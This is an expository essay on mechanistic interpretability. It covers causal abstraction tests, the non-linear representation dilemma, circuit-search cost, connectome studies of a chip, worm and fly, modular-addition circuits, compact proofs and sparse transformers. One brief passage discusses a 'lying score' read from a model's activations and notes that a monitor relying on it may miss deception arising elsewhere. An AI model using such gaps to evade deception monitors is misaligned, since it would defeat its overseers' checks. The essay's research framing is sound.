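Interpretability researchers usually propose an algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. Under the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change inside the network always lead to matching results.

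Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of activations holds $S$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), $S$ should be 9. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the group of activations with their values from the run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be

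$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$$

Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If the activations held only $a$, the output would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. If the network didn't use them, the output would still be 6. One correct prediction could be luck, so the full test covers every pair of inputs, which comes to a million swaps with digits from 0 to 9.

This is activation patching with a prediction attached, so unlike a probe it tests whether the network uses $S$.

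Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level algorithm and $i$ a change made inside the network. A map $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and a map $\omega$ translates changes to the one into changes to the other. The algorithm describes the network if, for every change that has a translation,

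$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where "Solve" means running the system to get the values of all its variables. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

The paper shows that every mapping of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others, and treating different values of a variable as the same. In one example, a small network finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three middle neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, with negative results set to zero, and $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half their total. For 7 and 3, the neurons give 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. Ignoring the third neuron, merging the first two and keeping only which of them is positive leaves a single yes-or-no variable for whether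 the first number is larger. The network outputs the first number if it is larger and the second otherwise, so this simple description completely recovers the network's behavior from its parts.

Larger networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined "every", "no" and "not", and the researchers labelled them with an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on Google's BERT model got 88 per cent right on the hardest test, and a simpler design got 46 per cent. Swapping activations showed that the BERT network partly had the phrase-by-phrase structure and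 that the simpler one did not.

The researchers offer this in answer to people who doubt that complex networks can have high-level causal explanations, and they cite Lillicrap and Kording. The answer is only partial, because the researchers already had the algorithm that produced the labels, and nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does.

Even simple addition in a language model can be hard to describe accurately with a single algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, trained to add three numbers. The paper considers five hypotheses about each layer: the numbers are still separate, one of the three possible pairs has been added, or the whole sum is complete. It uses these hypotheses to show the problem with explanations that are only partly faithful to the network, and proposes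 combining several algorithms to describe the network more accurately.

### Too many explanations that fit

A test is only useful if wrong explanations fail it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction does not meet this standard without further restrictions.

The problem lies in how researchers locate a variable. A quantity such as $S$ may be spread over many neurons, so they transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. The definition allows any reversible transformation, and Sutter and colleagues proved that this makes it possible to match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer could give rise to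 every output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. They consider these assumptions reasonable for real models, though some can fail.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough transformation can compute the algorithm itself. It can recover the original input from the activations, compute any variable the algorithm uses, and produce new activations that lead to the desired output. The match then reflects the transformation more than the network.

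The researchers also showed that such transformations can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. They tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two larger sizes learn the task, but a flexible transformation matched the algorithm to all four. It also reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

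Two further findings make this result less damaging. The transformation failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests it had memorised its examples. When the researchers allowed only linear transformations (roughly, rotations), the match improved as the model became more capable, and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. We would expect this if linear maps were capturing something real, though the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring them. So a close match means little unless the researcher has limited the transformation in advance and tested it on new cases.

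Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then output 1 if either is true.

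The team used the field's two usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. The team tried only two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in several places.

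These explanations conflict because they describe different steps or put the same steps in different neurons. A researcher who stopped after finding one would have passed the field's own tests without knowing that the others existed. This is a problem particularly for reconstruction by comprehension. Any of the circuits is enough to predict the network's output, and Méloux and colleagues discuss settling for explanations that allow prediction or control.

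Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a stricter goal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations at every layer. They argue that a network has a single ideal explanation in this sense. A circuit that leaves out half the neurons would not fully satisfy their definition, however well it predicts the output. But an explanation that has to match more of the network is likely to be longer.

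Higher-level descriptions may also agree when the details differ. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which the algorithm a circuit carried out stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, even as the components changed. They recommend looking for what stays the same and treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. These findings give some support to the top-down preference for higher-level units, although researchers found the stable algorithms by examining circuits.

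### The cost of searching for circuits

Even if a network had only one good circuit, finding it could take a great deal of computation. A circuit in Gemma-2-2B could include or leave out each of the model's 208 attention heads, which gives $2^{208}$ combinations, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$, before counting neurons or connections. Méloux and colleagues, citing Adolfi and colleagues, say that enumerating all the possible circuits in a complex model is infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues used complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They found that many versions of the circuit search are intractable even in simple networks, though some more modest versions are tractable.

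Testing every subset of 208 components would take $2^{208}$ measurements, so researchers estimate the effect of each component separately and keep those that matter, which takes 208. This method may discard two heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other. It therefore relies on components having independent effects, which the top-down side doubts.

Hardness results show that no efficient method will work on every network, including ones contrived to be difficult. Some searches may still succeed. The results also apply more to finding the best or smallest circuit than to checking one already found.

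### Levels that need nothing from below

Proponents of the top-down approach need a different kind of formal result, which would show when they can safely ignore the parts. Anderson's successors in complexity science have tried to provide one. McKenzie describes levels as partly independent, so that scientists can understand one without referring to the others. Krakauer and colleagues expect coarse-graining to produce a few new variables, which would make up such a level.

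Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the Natural World*, turn this idea into a measurable condition, which they call informational closure. Let $X$ be the detailed states of a system and $Z$ a high-level variable calculated from them. The high level is closed if

$$I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}}) = 0$$

The left side measures how much the detailed past would help someone predict the future of $Z$ if they already knew the past of $Z$. If it is zero, the details add nothing. Suppose a dealer turns over the cards in a shuffled deck one at a time. The number of cards left is closed, because anyone who knows that 30 are left can predict that 29 will be left next, and seeing the order of the deck would not help. The colour of the card on show is not closed, because someone who could see the order of the deck would predict the next colour better than someone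 who had seen only the colours so far.

We could also ask whether the lying score that Huan and colleagues read from a model's activations is closed, with the network's layers in place of moments in time. It would be closed if its values up to one layer predicted its value at the next as well as the full set of activations did. Steering can work even if the score is not closed, since pushing on a variable may change behaviour even when many other things affect it. But a monitor that uses only the score may then miss a lie forming elsewhere in the activations.

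Palessandro describes how to find the smallest description that is sufficient for a given prediction. Choose something to predict and how far ahead to predict it, then put two detailed states in the same group whenever they lead to the same sequence of results:

$$\omega \sim \omega' \iff \Psi_H(\omega) = \Psi_H(\omega')$$

Here $\omega$ and $\omega'$ are detailed states, and $\Psi_H$ gives the values of the chosen quantity over the next $H$ steps. The resulting groups keep exactly the distinctions that matter for the prediction. Such a description always exists, but it may be long. If nearly every state leads to a different sequence of values, there are nearly as many groups as states, and the description is no easier to use than the full system. The best grouping also depends on what is being predicted, so a description that helps predict one kind of deception may not help with another.

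### Difficult cases and trained networks

Undecidability and hardness proofs typically work by constructing difficult cases, such as a magnet that runs arbitrary programs. Training instead produces networks by adjusting weights to fit data that has patterns. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of this process is already taking shape. They say it resembles physics more than older mathematical work on guarantees, with accurate predictions about the average case taking priority over rigorous bounds on the worst case. They expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. They also expect it to describe broad statistics of training, with particular mechanisms left to interpretability, much as the study of organisms is left to biology rather than physics.

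The central question therefore has to be settled by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if it is false. A proof that some networks have no short or findable explanation does not refute the conjecture, because training may rarely produce those networks. A worked example such as the network that finds the larger of two numbers does not establish it either, because that network was designed to be easy to explain.

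## Systems whose wiring is known: a microprocessor, a worm and a fly

We can test whether a method explains a whole from its parts by trying it on something people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, an early chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

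Engineers explain such a chip in layers. Transistors make up logic gates, and gates make up adders and small stores for numbers called registers. Using these, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and acts on it. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

### Removing transistors one at a time

One of those methods is the lesion study, which is the same idea as ablation in a neural network:

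1. They chose a transistor and forced its input high, so that it stayed on permanently.
2. They started one of the games.
3. If the chip failed to draw the game's first frame, they counted the transistor as necessary for that game.
4. They repeated this for every transistor and every game.

Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

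None of the 186 transistors is specialised for a game. Each helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and presumably one game needed that operation before its first frame while the others did not. Testing a fourth game would probably have changed the list. Calling them "Donkey Kong transistors", "Space Invaders transistors" and so on would suggest that they are specialised, and Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it did not show what any of them do.

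Methods that only observe the chip did no better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, much as a Hopfieldian would. Some of these patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real high-level variables, but finding them explains very little about how the chip computes. The study therefore raises difficulties for top-down as well as bottom-up analysis.

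He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability researchers to borrow from neuroscience, cite Anderson for the view that lower-level descriptions reveal little about how neural networks behave. The chip supports a weaker claim, that a complete low-level description does not by itself supply the right intermediate concepts. The transistor-level description was complete enough to run the games, and engineers can explain the whole chip in terms of its parts. But Jonas and Kording, who had every part and connection and could change anything, did not find those concepts with their methods. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

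They also made the task harder than it had to be by simulating only the start of each game and not controlling which instructions the chip was running. They think removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one kind of sum.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, nearly 40 years ago. But a connectome contains less information than a chip's wiring diagram. The connectome records which neurons connect at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and how many synapses each pair shares. It does not record how strongly a synapse acts, and often leaves unclear whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.

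Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

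They then compared these responses with a simulation built from the wiring diagram. They estimated the strength of each connection from synapse counts, inferred whether it was excitatory or inhibitory from gene activity, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than others. But its predictions of the size of each response had an $R^2$ below zero, which means they were less accurate than assigning every pair the same average response.

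One possible reason was that the simulation's connections had the wrong strengths and signs. When Randi and colleagues fitted these to the measurements, without allowing any new connections, agreement improved but stayed poor. Another reason was that some signals do not travel through the wiring, because neurons can release chemicals that drift to distant neurons. For example, activating a neuron called RID set off three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay silent. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, those responses shrank or disappeared.

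The worm is therefore weak evidence that a whole cannot be derived from its parts, because nobody had a full description of the parts or how they interact. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions, or from the worms, which the researchers had immobilised and genetically altered in ways that made them sluggish. The measured map predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which suggests better information about interactions helps. But someone who uses that map has already observed much of the behaviour that a derivation would have to predict.

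### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet attempts to predict its activity from its wiring have gone better. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, early simulations covered about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons and relied on guessed connections, so they could predict little about particular neurons. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used a nearly complete wiring diagram of the central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

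They gave every neuron the same simple rule:

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, $g$ is the input from other neurons, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage changes. If $v$ rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Its firing then changes the input to each neuron it connects to by

$$\Delta g = s \times n \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

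where $n$ is the number of synapses between the two neurons and $s$ is +1 for an excitatory neuron or −1 for an inhibitory one. The 0.275 was the only number the team chose freely. It took the others from earlier work.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron in living flies to see which ones made the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model was right about 101 of them. But only 14 types had any effect, so someone who answered "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. The model was right about 84 per cent of the predictions outside this test.

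Some of the successes are more impressive than the percentages. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. The model also correctly predicted a difference between two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both groups connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, with 103 and 78 synapses, but only the first activates it strongly. Nobody could have predicted this from the direct connections alone. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the target, although experiments have yet to confirm this explanation.

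These are derivations in roughly Anderson's sense, because the team worked out facts about the whole from the parts before anyone had observed them. They are also coarse. Shiu and colleagues expected the model to show which neurons affect which, but not to give accurate firing rates. The model did badly with neurons that work by inhibition, because all its neurons are silent until something activates them, so there was no activity to inhibit.

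For vision, wiring and a simple rule were not enough. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with the measured connections among 64 types of neuron. They set 734 unknown properties of the neurons and synapses by training the model to detect movement in videos, without using recordings from flies. The typical prediction across the ten best versions correctly gave the preference for light or dark of all 32 cell types with a known answer. The model also identified the neurons that detect the direction of movement. With random values for the 734 properties, it still predicted the light and dark preferences well but did poorly on direction.

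So the derivation needed a fact about the whole, that this part of the brain detects motion, which is the kind of knowledge a top-down researcher would start from. Lappalainen and colleagues also needed the detailed wiring, because training on the task gave poor predictions when the model contained only the connections between cell types.

### Newer results from the fly

A person can sometimes make such a prediction without a simulation. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, traced the inputs to six types of visual neuron and concluded that they help the fly see shapes by responding to the local orientation of what it sees. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in the review *Connectomes*, report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the predicted function for three of the six. Seung's prediction comes closer to reconstruction by comprehension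 than a simulation does, because the reasoning is short enough to follow.

The review also describes a simulation of the fly's nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord. The simulation pointed to a three-neuron circuit that produces the rhythm of leg movements. The same work predicted that an untested neuron, DNb08, would also drive rhythmic leg movements, and activating it in living flies produced them. Kyllmann and Keesey still conclude that wiring is necessary but rarely sufficient for understanding what a circuit does.

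*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far. The researchers simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, using the parameter values from Shiu and colleagues' model and no training. They first tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, and seven passed outright. Several of the others failed for identifiable reasons. For example, the neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate its motor neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection that real flies have but the wiring diagram omits.

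They then put the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95 per cent of the sources of an odour. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18 per cent. The exact wiring clearly matters, but the result only partly derives navigation from it, because a hand-written rule does the steering by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network mainly supplies a number for how strongly to approach or avoid the smell. When Minnick and colleagues disabled the brain region that produces this number and fixed the number themselves, the fly still found every source in a simpler arena.

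### Why a neural network is more like the chip

Most of what held back the worm and fly studies does not affect artificial networks. The weights give the exact strength and sign of every connection, the code specifies the rule for each neuron, and no signals travel outside the connections. Researchers can also read and change every weight and activation exactly. Interpretability researchers therefore start with a working copy of the whole system, which is roughly what researchers simulating the fly hope to end up with.

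Jonas and Kording had full access to the chip, just as researchers have to a network, so the chip is a problem for the argument by Potts and by Kästner and Crook that full access should make networks easier to understand. A trained network may also be harder to understand than a chip, because a chip's designers build it from modules with known functions, while nobody knows in advance whether a language model contains anything like an adder.

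Interpretability researchers have some of what Jonas and Kording wished for. They can choose inputs that isolate one operation, as Pandey did for agreement with false statements. They can compare many networks, or train new ones for the purpose.

Hu and colleagues describe several mistakes that neuroscientists learned to avoid and that better access to a system does not prevent. One is to assume that a system uses all the information researchers can find inside it. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Similarly, a probe that reads information from a language model does not by itself show that the model uses that information.

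Another is to infer what a part does from what happens when it stops working. If researchers suddenly silence a brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song immediately gets much worse. If they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much the bird needs the region.

Studying parts one at a time can also hide how they work together. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one half alone could not have established.

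## Small networks that have been reverse-engineered completely

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by training a very small network on a task they fully understand. They can then examine every weight and check the network's output for every input. If bottom-up interpretability could not rebuild the whole from its parts even in this case, there would be little reason to try it on a language model.

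### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on the others too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

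Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the network adds. It treats each number as a position on a dial, and it uses five dials at once. On each dial, adding 1 turns the hand by a fixed angle

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. The network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into positions on each dial, which it stores as $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
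2. The attention heads and neurons combine these to get the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles on a dial, these are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights use a similar identity to compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is at the same position as the sum.
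4. The network adds up the results from the five dials, and the answer with the highest score wins:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Take $a = 70$ and $b = 60$. The sum is 130, so the right answer is $130 - 113 = 17$. For $c = 17$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every dial. All five cosines are therefore 1, and the score is 5. For $c = 18$, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. (The real network gives some dials more weight than others, but the principle is the same.)

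One dial would not be enough to identify the right answer reliably. On the dial with $k = 14$, the answer 25 lands almost exactly where 17 does and scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network output 25 instead. But 25 scores much lower on some of the other dials, so its total is only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five made the loss, a measure of error, much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other frequencies had been slightly hurting performance. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas built from sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

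This is reconstruction by replacement for most of the network, and the account is short enough for a person to follow. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if someone sets a simple network's weights using cosine formulas instead of training it, the probability that it adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Theorists can also explain why the parts produce correct answers together. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron in a trained network gives a biased signal because it uses only one frequency and one starting angle. When the neurons are varied enough, their biases cancel and their combined output indicates the right answer. The paper thus derives the network's reliable addition from its neurons, even though no single neuron can add reliably.

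The sudden jump in ability also had a gradual cause. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it could use only the five frequencies. The adding circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. But the researchers devised this measure after studying the finished network, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come, which, as with superconductivity, was harder than explaining it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general method when training continues on too little data.

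### Clocks and pizzas

An explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They concluded that some networks used the Clock, their name for the method Nanda and colleagues had described, and others used a second method, which they called the Pizza.

Both methods begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which "slice" the midpoint is in. For one frequency $w$, the scores are

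$$\mathrm{Clock:}\quad \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\mathrm{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with six circles it got them all right.

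The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared most closely differed in whether attention could vary with the input. The network with variable attention looked like a Clock, and the one with fixed attention looked like a Pizza. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent. A researcher who assumed that all such networks were Clocks would therefore have found fairly good support for a wrong explanation.

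Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks unexplained.

Later work suggests that the networks have more in common than this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that they all use a rough version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates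 that lie near one another on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Their theory also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks closely matched this.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all the neurons that used the same frequency and looked at the shape their activity formed. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza networks, that shape was a flat disc, as the Pizza method would predict. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

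Even the measurements that separated the two methods may be misleading. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with several learning rules all score as Clocks on Zhong and colleagues' main measure. But these networks receive the two numbers through separate weights, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons in a design of that kind formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which matches neither method.

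The sum of cosines has therefore held up as a description of the output, but researchers were still revising their account of how the neurons produce it nearly three years later, even though the network has only one layer and does simple arithmetic. This suggests that researchers can be right about the overall algorithm before they are right about the parts. They are now making progress on why training produces these parts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how each neuron settles on a single frequency during training, and extends the account to operations other than ordinary modular addition.

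### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Since a wrong explanation can fit quite well, researchers need a stricter way to judge explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. A small network's accuracy can always be proved without an explanation by running the network on every input, but a good explanation should make most of that work unnecessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because a wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee and a complicated one gives a long proof.

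Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single attention head and no neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent, and they all worked about the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and it copies the number it attends to most.

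The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used more or less of this explanation. Three of them show the pattern:

| How the proof works | Computer operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main paths and check simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

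The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. The last proof is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker. That guarantee also depended heavily on details of the explanation, falling from 70 to 35 per cent when the team left out a refinement based on their finding that some quantities barely vary.

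The networks are as accurate in the last row as in the first. The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could move a score up or down by 0.01. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and move the score by about 0.1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the same direction and move the score by 1, which may be enough to change the answer. The problem gets worse when one component's errors feed into the next.

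Gross and colleagues ran into this problem. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. The product is very close to one simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in it. Replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. But when the team simplified each table separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

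This result quantifies the worry that explanations of separate parts do not combine. Each table had a good approximate explanation, and the network as a whole worked, but nobody had a short explanation of why the errors stayed small when the tables were combined. The only way to check that they did was to multiply the tables, which meant giving up the shortcut. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short, understandable explanation exists. If so, combining explanations of the parts will get harder with every layer.

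The description "attend to the largest number and copy it" still predicts these networks' answers almost perfectly, even though it yields only a weak guarantee. But small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proving what a network does in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead.

### Training networks with fewer connections

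Another option is to build networks whose parts interact less. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it when every other component was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

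The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

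Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They had derived a behaviour of the whole model from its parts and then confirmed it, so this is a small case of reconstruction by derivation.

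Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to learn which patterns to look for in ordinary models.

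Researchers have also begun to train sparse models as translations of ordinary ones. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and made the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark.

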